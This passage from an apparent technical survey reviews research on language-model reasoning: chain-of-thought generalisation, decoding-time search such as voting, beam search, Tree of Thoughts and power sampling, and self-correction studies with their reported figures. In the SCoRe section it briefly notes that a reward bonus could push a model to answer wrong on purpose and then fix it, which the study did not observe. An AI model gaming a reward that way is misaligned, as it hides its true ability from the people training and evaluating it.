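The theorem puts an upper limit on the error, but it doesn't show that the error must grow as the questions become less familiar. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the bound is at least B, which the error can't exceed anyway. The claim of a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

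### How far the letter experiments carry over

The pattern was similar in networks ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. But the larger networks were trained on the same narrow task, so this comparison tests the effect of size, not of broader training. When a model is trained on only two operations, always on strings of four letters, little in that training would favor rules that also work for other operations or lengths. Large language models are trained on far more varied tasks and lengths. In the letter experiments, models handled new lengths better when their training text was arranged to vary the effective length.

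Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the letter task. On the missing pair, Llama 3 8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%, so broad pretraining did not by itself solve the problem. This is their best evidence that the results carry over. But the models could only learn the meaning of the operation labels from the narrow fine-tuning data, so the result is better evidence of how models generalise from such data than of how they use skills learned from varied text.

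The models failed on new combinations, but their accuracy rose quickly when examples of the missing combination made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. It also suggests that the models had already learned most of what they needed, since so few examples could hardly teach a whole procedure.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. In Stechly and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo extended a method far beyond its worked examples for coin flips but not for stacks of blocks. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a question lies from a commercial model's training data, because that data is secret. The strong form of their claim is therefore hard to test, since any success could be due to similar material in the training data. Their experiments still show that a model can write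 fluent, partly correct steps without having learned the rule behind them.

### Prompts and training signals

Prompting depends on training, because a prompt works by eliciting behaviour that earlier training has linked to its words. When a prompt for steps succeeds, it can show that the model didn't need rewards for its own steps, but not that it reasons without any training signal.

Olmo-3-7B is a complicated example of this because the reasoning models that wrote its traces were probably trained with rewards. PaLM 540B is clearer evidence because it improved when asked for steps in 2022, before developers had reasoning models to copy from.

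Part of the effect of reinforcement learning is to change how a model begins its answer, which a prompt can also do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B would start with the "Okay" opening from 14% to 65%. When the base model continued from openings written by the trained model, it scored 78%, slightly more than the trained model itself. The trained model scored only 44% when it continued from the base model's openings. On harder competition problems, a fixed opening recovers less of the gain.

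A model's accuracy can depend on its prompt even after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B this way, and it scored 90% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training. With a different prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, it scored 54%. Forcing its reply to start with a blank line and "Okay" brought the score to 92%.

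## Can search at decoding time replace training?

Search at decoding time selects among several partial or complete solutions from an unchanged model. It can raise accuracy considerably if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct solution. Some tasks already have one, such as a set of tests for a computer program. For others, researchers have often trained a verifier, in which case search replaces only part of the training.

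### From voting to beam search

The simplest method is majority voting, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. The model writes many chains of thought for the same question, sampling tokens with some randomness, and a program returns the most common final answer. In the paper's tests, voting was clearly more accurate than a single chain of thought on every set of arithmetic and common-sense questions, for all four models, including PaLM 540B. The method needs no verifier, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. It also can't choose between proofs or essays, because two good ones rarely have the same wording.

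In best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions and a verifier picks the one with the highest score. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a variant that adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. Three solutions that end in 9 and score 0.5 each would beat a single solution that ends in 7 and scores 0.9.

Beam search uses the verifier after every step instead of waiting for a complete solution. With 16 candidates at a time, Snell and colleagues' version can work like this:

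1. The model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The verifier scores each one by how likely it is to lead to a right answer.
3. The program keeps the best four and discards the rest.
4. The model writes four possible next steps for each, which makes 16 candidates again, and the program returns to the scoring stage until the solutions are complete.

If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only about one complete solution in 1,024 will be right. With a program that could recognise a right step, the model would need about two attempts per step, or 20 in total. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows more generally that the computation best-of-N needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, whereas the computation needed for the paper's version of beam search grows in proportion to that number. Best-of-N may still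 need fewer samples if the model is likely to get every step right.

### Searching a tree

In the Game of 24, a first move such as 4 + 9 can make it impossible to reach 24, and a model that writes a single chain cannot go back and change it. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose several possible equations at each of the three steps. GPT-4 then rated each candidate three times, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", on whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. A program kept the five best candidates and prompted GPT-4 for the next equations. The table shows results on 100 relatively hard games.

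| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one right among 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains had failed after the first equation. The search raised the success rate from 4% to 74% without changing the weights, so GPT-4 had most of the arithmetic and judgement it needed. But it also relied heavily on Yao and colleagues, who decided what counted as a step, wrote separate prompts for proposing and rating, and had a program keep the records.

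The search also used a lot of compute. It visited about 70 positions per game and made four model calls for each, as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out, for a total of about 280 calls. Sampling 100 chains is a strong alternative here, because a program can check the equations and pick out a correct one without an answer key. These results are from May 2023, and a short conventional program could solve every game by trying all the combinations.

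Tree of Thoughts, as used here, discards a candidate for good once it falls out of the best five. Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers originally developed for playing games, can go back to it. The method repeats four stages:

1. Select: starting from the question, the program follows promising steps to a partial solution.
2. Expand: the model writes one or more possible next steps.
3. Evaluate: a verifier scores the new step directly, or the model completes the solution from there and the verifier scores the result.
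4. Back up: the program uses this score to update the record of every earlier step on the path.

A standard rule for the first stage picks the step with the highest value of

average score + c · √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of times the program has taken this step from that position, and c sets how much the program favours steps it has rarely tried. Suppose the program has visited a position 20 times. It took one step 15 times, with an average score of 0.6, and another five times, with an average of 0.4. With c = 1, the first step gets 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 and the second gets 0.4 + 0.77 = 1.17, so the program tries the second one next.

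### More samples, same odds

Suppose 10% of a model's solutions are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A hundred samples will almost certainly include a right solution. But 9% of all samples are right and accepted, and another 9% are wrong and accepted. A program that returns one of the accepted solutions at random is therefore right half the time, however many samples the model writes. In general, if a share p of solutions is right and the verifier accepts a share a of the right ones and b of the wrong ones, then

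share of accepted solutions that are right = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

On a harder problem, where only 1% of solutions are right, the same verifier would leave the program with an 8% chance.

More samples can help if the wrong solutions differ from one another, but not if the verifier keeps accepting the same mistake. When the wrong solutions differ, the right answer may win a vote among the solutions the verifier accepts. *SSRL* (2025) reports that voting over more samples added little on question-answering tasks, even though the right answer was often among the samples. This is probably because the same wrong answers kept coming up.

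Recent models have the same difficulty. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can organise scattered information into a hierarchy. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by majority vote raised its score by 0.5 points but used three times the tokens. Comparing each run with the reference answer and choosing the best, which simulates a perfect verifier, raised the score by 4.5 points.

More search can lower accuracy, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that the verifier overrates. Snell and colleagues found that beam search beat best-of-N with a small budget but often did worse with a large one. On easy problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew. Some of the solutions it chose ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

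### How accurate does a verifier have to be?

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how good a verifier must be for tree search to be worthwhile. An open model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote short programs to solve GSM8K problems and wrote database queries to answer questions from the Spider and Bird collections. The researchers simulated verifiers of different quality by randomly inverting some of the programs' true scores.

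Best-of-N improved steadily as the verifier got better. Tree search did worse than best-of-N when the verifier's accuracy was 80% or less, and began to do better at about 90%. Tree search depends more on the verifier because a high score for a wrong partial program can keep it from exploring the right ones.

When shown a right and a wrong program, most real verifiers scored the right one higher less than 90% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On Spider, CodeLlama-13B did so 58% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 77%. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 67% to 90% when the researchers ran the programs first, rejected those that failed to run and showed it the output of the others. The table gives the share of Spider questions that CodeLlama-13B answered correctly with different verifiers. Without search, it answered 62.3% correctly.

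| Verifier | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with program output | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B trained as a verifier, with program output | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 71.0% | 76.2% |

When CodeLlama-13B judged its own queries without training or program output, searching gave worse results than not searching. With both, it was nearly as useful for best-of-N as a perfect verifier. Tree search gained a statistically significant advantage only with the perfect verifier. It was also slow, taking about 300 seconds per question on Bird with the untrained CodeLlama-13B as verifier, compared with 17 seconds for best-of-N.

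Chen and colleagues conclude that language models aren't yet accurate enough judges for tree search, but this was already doubtful for one of their tasks, GSM8K. GPT-4 Turbo picked the right program 94% of the time on that task, above the 90% threshold, but they didn't run a search with it because of the cost. Newer models are probably even better judges. The threshold may also differ for other tasks and search methods.

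*When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that Monte Carlo tree search often improves results by 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. It usually adds little to open-ended writing. DeepSeek's developers tried tree search while working on R1 but abandoned it.

### Search or a larger model?

Training uses computation once, while search uses more for every question. Snell and colleagues asked when search is a better use of a fixed amount of computation than a larger model. They compared a PaLM 2 model that used search against one about 14 times as large that used greedy decoding.

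They estimated that training a model takes 6 operations per parameter for each token of training text, and that using it takes 2 per parameter for each token it writes. Let R be the number of tokens the model will write in its lifetime, divided by the number it was trained on. A model can then match the total cost of one with M times as many parameters if it writes

M + 3(M − 1) / R

times as many tokens per question. For M = 14 and R = 0.16, that is about 258 times as many. For a heavily used model with R = 22, it is only about 16 times as many.

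On competition mathematics, search was generally the better use of computation for easy and medium problems, particularly when R was low. The larger model usually did better on hard problems or when R was high. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. None of the search methods made much progress at the hardest level. Search can find a solution that the model seldom writes, but it helps little when the model almost never writes one.

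The set-up favours search in two ways. The larger model did not use search. The researchers also chose the best search method for each level of difficulty, without counting the compute for the 2,048 attempts per problem that they used to measure difficulty.

The search also relied on training. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier to score steps, because they thought models at the time could not check this kind of mathematics from a prompt alone. Their result therefore shows that search can make up for a smaller model, but not that it can replace training on steps.

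### Equal budgets

More recent studies have compared voting and best-of-N with methods that let a model build on its earlier attempts. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) made this comparison on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, with about 256,000 tokens per problem. One long attempt, in which the model periodically summarised its progress and continued, did significantly better than a vote over 16 attempts of 16,000 tokens each. This fits the theory of serial computation, since running 16 separate attempts doesn't lengthen the longest chain.

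Other methods briefly train the model on the problem it is solving. *Policy of Thoughts* (2026) reports that updating a small set of added weights between attempts beat best-of-N, even though best-of-N had a token budget a third larger. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), a model that updated its weights on eight of its own attempts outscored a vote over 18 attempts by 12.8 points on "minority accuracy", while using less computation. Judging by its name, this metric concerns right answers that most attempts miss, which would make it a particularly hard test for voting.

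These comparisons are stronger evidence against voting and best-of-N than against search in general. They also suggest that, even for a single problem, some of the computation may be better used to update the model's weights.

### Sampling whole solutions by their probability

A program can also guide a search by the probabilities that the model gives its own text, which requires no verifier. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) does this for a tree of thoughts. Its program always extends the partial solution with the smallest ratio of steps to probability. If the model gives a three-step solution a probability of 0.37, the search extends at most eight partial solutions before it reaches a complete answer, which may be wrong. On tasks that included Blocksworld and sorting lists, this method did as well as or better than the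 search methods of Yao and colleagues when the number of model calls was limited.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied the idea to whole solutions. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's likely solutions even likelier. If so, it should be possible to get a similar effect by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution,

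p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z

where x is a complete sequence of tokens, p(x) is its probability under the base model, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Karan and Du used α = 4, so a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. They call this power sampling.

Sampling at low temperature looks similar, but it raises the probability of each next token to a power separately. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A has a single continuation, and the whole sequence has a probability of 0.44. Opening B has two continuations, and each whole sequence has a probability of 0.28. With α = 2, the weights of the openings are:

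| | Opening A | Opening B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.44² = 0.194 | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 | 38% |
| Power sampling | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 | 55% |

Low temperature favours the opening whose continuations have more total probability, while power sampling favours the one that leads to the single most likely solution. Power sampling could help in reasoning, where a step may look promising because it has many continuations, even though none is very good.

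Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du therefore used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two probabilities. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. The program accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability

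min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. After ten such attempts, the model moves on to the next block. With enough attempts, the results would follow the sharpened distribution exactly.

The next table shows accuracy for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

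| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling scored 25 points higher than ordinary sampling and came within four points of a model trained with reinforcement learning on problems of the same kind. However, low temperature alone accounts for 19 of those 25 points and takes almost no extra computation. The gain from reinforcement learning also looks smaller when measured against low-temperature sampling, at less than 10 points, compared with 29 over ordinary sampling.

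Power sampling needed nearly nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made power sampling up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting answers mainly from places where the model was unsure of the next token. Their version scored 75.8% on MATH-500 with the same model.

### Does power sampling work for the reason given?

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that Karan and Du's sampling procedure did not converge when run for 400 steps. As the sharpening exponent α rose, the procedure increasingly accepted only more probable text, and then got stuck. A converged sampler would keep moving between solutions in proportion to their sharpened probabilities.

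Power-SMC, a faster method that writes 64 solutions side by side and periodically copies the ones with the most weight, had a similar problem. Within 64 tokens of each round of copying, the weight was concentrated on the equivalent of about eight solutions. By the end, all 64 solutions came from only six different beginnings.

Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, in which the model writes 16 solutions at low temperature, and every 64 tokens a program keeps the four most probable and copies them to make 16 again. This is close to beam search with the base model's own probabilities in place of a verifier, though they describe it as best-of-N with resampling. On MATH-500, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 63.1% at low temperature, 70.0% with the simpler method and 70.6% with Power-SMC.

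Ordinary best-of-N, which chooses the complete solution with the highest average log-probability per token, scored 67.2%. Its gain over low temperature was about half of Power-SMC's, so the resampling matters. On GPQA, best-of-N did slightly worse than low temperature. The accuracy comparison leaves out Karan and Du's sampler.

To test whether the sharpened distribution is a good target, the researchers fine-tuned models to match it directly. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4% on MATH-500, the best result of any method they tried with that model. Phi-3.5-mini did worse after this fine-tuning than with Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B began giving very short answers, because every extra token makes a sequence less probable. The inexact samplers apparently avoided this problem because they did not converge.

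The critique weakens the explanation of why power sampling works more than the evidence that the base model has unused ability. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 39% to 70% with unchanged weights, whatever the selection method was doing. On these problems, the base model's more probable solutions tend to be right, but ordinary sampling often misses them.

That won't hold for every question. In the invented example about Tesla, 30% of the chains lead to radon, the correct answer, 50% lead to copper and 20% get the age wrong. If each group were a single chain, sharpening with α = 4 would lower the chance of radon from 30% to 11%. An outcome reward could raise that chance instead, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right.

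### Looking up the facts

A model can also search for documents between reasoning steps, and two methods from 2022 do this without changing its weights. Self-Ask, introduced by Press and colleagues, uses worked examples to prompt the model to write follow-up questions that a search engine can answer. IRCoT uses each new sentence of the chain of thought to retrieve passages, which the model can read before it writes the next sentence.

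Search-R1 (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning with an outcome reward to train a model to write its own queries. Its developers found that it outperformed IRCoT when both used the same Qwen2.5 models and question sets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. But some of the training questions came from HotpotQA, so part of the gain on that set may come from practice with similar questions.

Training can also help a model use facts it already has. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a majority vote over 32 immediate answers on questions of factual recall. Reinforcement learning did better for all nine combinations of model and question set, and asking for a chain of thought closed only part of the gap. The comparison doesn't equalise computation, since training had already used a lot of it. But it suggests that voting over 32 samples is a poor substitute for training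 when the model knows a fact but rarely gives it as its answer.

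## Can a model improve its answer by criticising it?

In self-critique, a model judges and revises its own answer. Prompting alone can work well when answers are easy to check, but on many other problems models spoil right answers about as often as they fix wrong ones. Feedback from outside the model can help, though many models use even perfect feedback badly. Researchers have also trained models to correct themselves, and in the best-known case, most of the gain in mathematics came from leaving right answers unchanged.

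### Fixing and spoiling

Let A be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − A) · f − A · s

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if A is below f / (f + s). An accurate model has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to fix, so it can lose accuracy even if it rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one.

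Zhang tested 29 open models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy if the model starts above 87%, and it started at 89%. It fixed 122 answers and spoiled 159, so its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers. It spoiled 19.1% of its right ones but gained 25.5 points because it had started at 17.4%.

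That starting score is suspiciously low. The slightly older Llama 3 8B averaged about 75% on Mirzadeh and colleagues' versions of these problems when the prompt included worked examples. Much of the gain may therefore come from making up for a poor first attempt. Overall, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task.

The break-even point also limits what repeated revision can achieve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that f and s stay the same in every round. Accuracy after t rounds is then

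A_t = L − (1 − s − f)^t · (L − A_0), where L = f / (f + s)

Accuracy moves towards L whether it starts above or below it. With repeated revision, Llama 3.1 70B would settle at about 87% on BoolQ. In tests of eight models, the formula closely matched the results of five rounds of revision, although we might expect f to fall over time as the easiest errors disappear. If something prevents the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, s is zero and L is 100%.

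### The answer key in the loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) popularised revision by prompting. It uses three prompts to have one model write an answer, give specific feedback on it, and rewrite the answer using that feedback. The model repeats the last two steps up to four times.

The revised versions did better on most of the seven tasks, as judged by people and automatic measures. With GPT-4, the score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Mathematics scores hardly changed, and GPT-4's rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the models whether an answer was wrong, their mathematics scores rose by more than five points.

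Other researchers had reported large gains on reasoning tasks from two similar methods, RCI and Reflexion. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out that these methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The table compares two rounds of revision with and without this stopping rule.

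| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised without the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If the answer key determines which answers get revised, even random guessing would look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong choice with a random untried option would fix half the errors in two rounds, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

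Self-Refine didn't depend on an answer key, but Huang and colleagues had a different objection to it. One of its tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback prompt did, and ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full request in the first prompt, a later version of the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

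Rewording the critique prompt didn't make self-criticism improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried three versions on Llama 2, and one round of revision lowered its GSM8K score from 62% to between 43.5% and 58%. Zhang compared five wordings on BoolQ with 11 newer models. All five lowered average accuracy, and those that urged a change more strongly lowered it more.

### Finding the mistake or fixing it

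To revise well, a model has to find an error and then correct it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly. For the fifth, a program did most of the marking.

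GPT-4 did best of the five models, but it identified the step with the error, or correctly said there was none, only 52.9% of the time. When models judged every step separately, and especially when they reasoned about each one, they more often reported errors in chains that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. The model rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to produce a different one, and continued from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers and turned 0% to 11% of right answers wrong. Rewriting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of wrong answers.

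Knowing a mistake's location isn't always enough to correct it. On the shuffled objects task, PaLM 2 fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%. The 6.7% is three chains out of 45, so the 92.8% is uncertain. A model given the location also learns that a mistake exists, which a model working alone would have to discover.

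On four of the five tasks, a small trained model found mistakes better than the much larger PaLM 2 did when prompted, even though the small model had not been trained on the task being tested. Its best score was 38%, well below the 60% to 70% that the researchers estimated this kind of revision needs. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that later models, including one fine-tuned for mathematics, still had trouble locating errors in mathematical solutions even when they were shown a correct solution.

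### When answers are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found clear gains without outside feedback. They tested five models on logic problems, hard reasoning questions, expert-level exam questions and three word games. The largest gains were in Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, where the model has to make a logical formula true. For example:

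(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

If A, B and C are all true, the last bracket fails. Changing B to false satisfies all three brackets. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the brackets.

The next table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. "Fixed" and "spoiled" are percentages of all questions, including those whose answers the revision left unchanged.

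| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT fixed | SAT spoiled | BBEH fixed | BBEH spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 3.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 9.75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 2.9% |

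A reliable check helps a model fix more wrong answers and spoil fewer right ones. The model can leave an answer alone once the check confirms it, and a bracket that fails the check shows it what to change. Without a check, asking a model to reconsider is little more than asking it to try again. If it answered afresh with the same chance A of being right, it would fix a share A of its wrong answers and spoil a share 1 − A of its right ones, so its overall accuracy would stay the same.

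Claude Haiku 4.5's results on BBEH look much like this. It started with 140 right answers out of 400, changed 53 of those to wrong answers, and corrected 51 of the other 260. If all the questions were equally hard, it would get about the same totals by answering a random 58% of them afresh.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate 23 BBEH tasks by how easy their answers are to check. These ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (Spearman's ρ = 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match in rank). Word sorting gained 7.9 points, while movie recommendation, which offers little to check an answer against, lost 4.3. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles rated fairly hard to check. Tasks that needed more reasoning also tended to gain more (ρ = 0.54), so on some of them a second attempt may help by adding computation.

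Huang and colleagues' objection to uneven prompts applies partly to SAT. The first prompt asked for an assignment that satisfies every clause, but only the revision prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one. The study also didn't compare revision with other ways to use the same computation. The results still show that the models could check and repair these answers without new training, but including the clause-by-clause instruction in the first prompt might have worked as well.

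Criticising its own answer may not help a model even when the answer is easy to check. In the Game of 24, a model can check its equation with simple arithmetic. Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Output Critique* that one round of Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 84.7% to 52.0%. It corrected wrong answers in 5.1% of the games and spoiled correct ones in 37.8%. It raised GPT-4o's success rate from 17.3% to 33.7%. Rahmani and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the problem as a list of variables and constraints before trying again. This raised GPT-4o-mini from 38.8% to 87.8% and left R1 almost unchanged at 85.7%. The method is closer to a better prompt for solving the problem than to criticism of the answer.

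### Feedback that is always right

If models fail mainly because they can't judge their answers, accurate outside feedback should solve most of the problem. A model writing code can get such feedback by running the code and reading the error messages. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate feedback is enough by giving 19 models writing tasks with exact requirements, such as a set number of words, words in fixed positions or a limit on sentence length. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation. If a text had 87 words and the target was 80, for example, the program would report that it was seven words too long. Each model had up to eight revisions.

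Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The quality of the first drafts didn't explain them either. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same drafts, all written by GLM, Llama succeeded on 85.4% of the length tasks and GLM on 8.3%.

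Most of the failed attempts repeated an earlier draft word for word at some point. So when a model started repeating itself, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation, leaving only the task, the current draft and the feedback. Llama then produced a new draft 42 percentage points more often, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. GLM's success rate rose by 5 points, to 8.3%.

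These tasks test counting and editing more than reasoning, so a model that can't cut exactly seven words may still use a failed test to repair a program. However, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *Feedback Friction*, in which models kept wrong answers despite targeted critiques from a source that had the correct answers. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that the strongest models no longer have serious difficulty using feedback to meet simple writing constraints.

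Training affects how models respond to feedback, but not always for the better. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both tended to leave the length unchanged when asked to cut a few words. After tuning, Llama mostly stopped doing this. Qwen made fewer edits that increased the error, but it left the length unchanged more often.

### Why imitating corrections failed

A developer could train a model on examples of good corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash before developing their own method, SCoRe. The model attempted each problem twice, with an instruction in between to correct any error, and was not told whether its first answer was right. The table gives results on MATH, with fixed and spoiled answers as percentages of all problems.

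| Method | First answer | Second answer | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple correction prompt | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus examples of right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
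| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model that imitates only successful corrections has no training examples in which the best response is to leave the answer unchanged. Adding such examples made the model less likely to spoil correct answers, but also less likely to revise answers in general. When the researchers added them to the paired answers, the model stopped correcting wrong answers as well as spoiling correct ones.

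Kumar and colleagues identify two problems. One is distribution shift. The examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the old mistakes but worse at correcting its new ones. The other is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with at most small edits. On the training problems, this scores as well as real correction.

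Reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift because the model practises on answers it has just written. It doesn't prevent collapse by itself. When Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded right second answers, both answers improved together and the model soon stopped changing them. SCoRe therefore has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, with a strong penalty if its first answers drift from those of the original model. It can't raise its reward by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to revise.
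2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus of α · (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 2 for being right both times, 0 for being wrong both times and −1 for spoiling a right answer. Taken as a total, this would encourage the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose and then fix it. That did not appear to happen on MATH, where first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. Removing the bonus lowered the accuracy of second answers from 64.4% to 62.6%, and leaving out the first stage of training lowered it to 61.4%.

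In the table, the simple prompt lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points, while revision raised SCoRe's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6. Spoiling fewer answers accounts for 14.4 of these points, and fixing more accounts for only 1.2. Self-Refine's prompts had already removed most of the spoiling without any training, but they didn't produce a net gain. Fixing improved more in programming. On HumanEval, SCoRe training raised the share of all problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed from 7.9% to 15.2% and lowered the share it spoiled from 4.9% to 3.0%.

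Rewarding only a single answer did not teach the model to revise. Its first answers were right 61.8% of the time, but revision lowered this to 59.4%. (Reasoning models may also check their work within a single chain, which this experiment didn't measure.)

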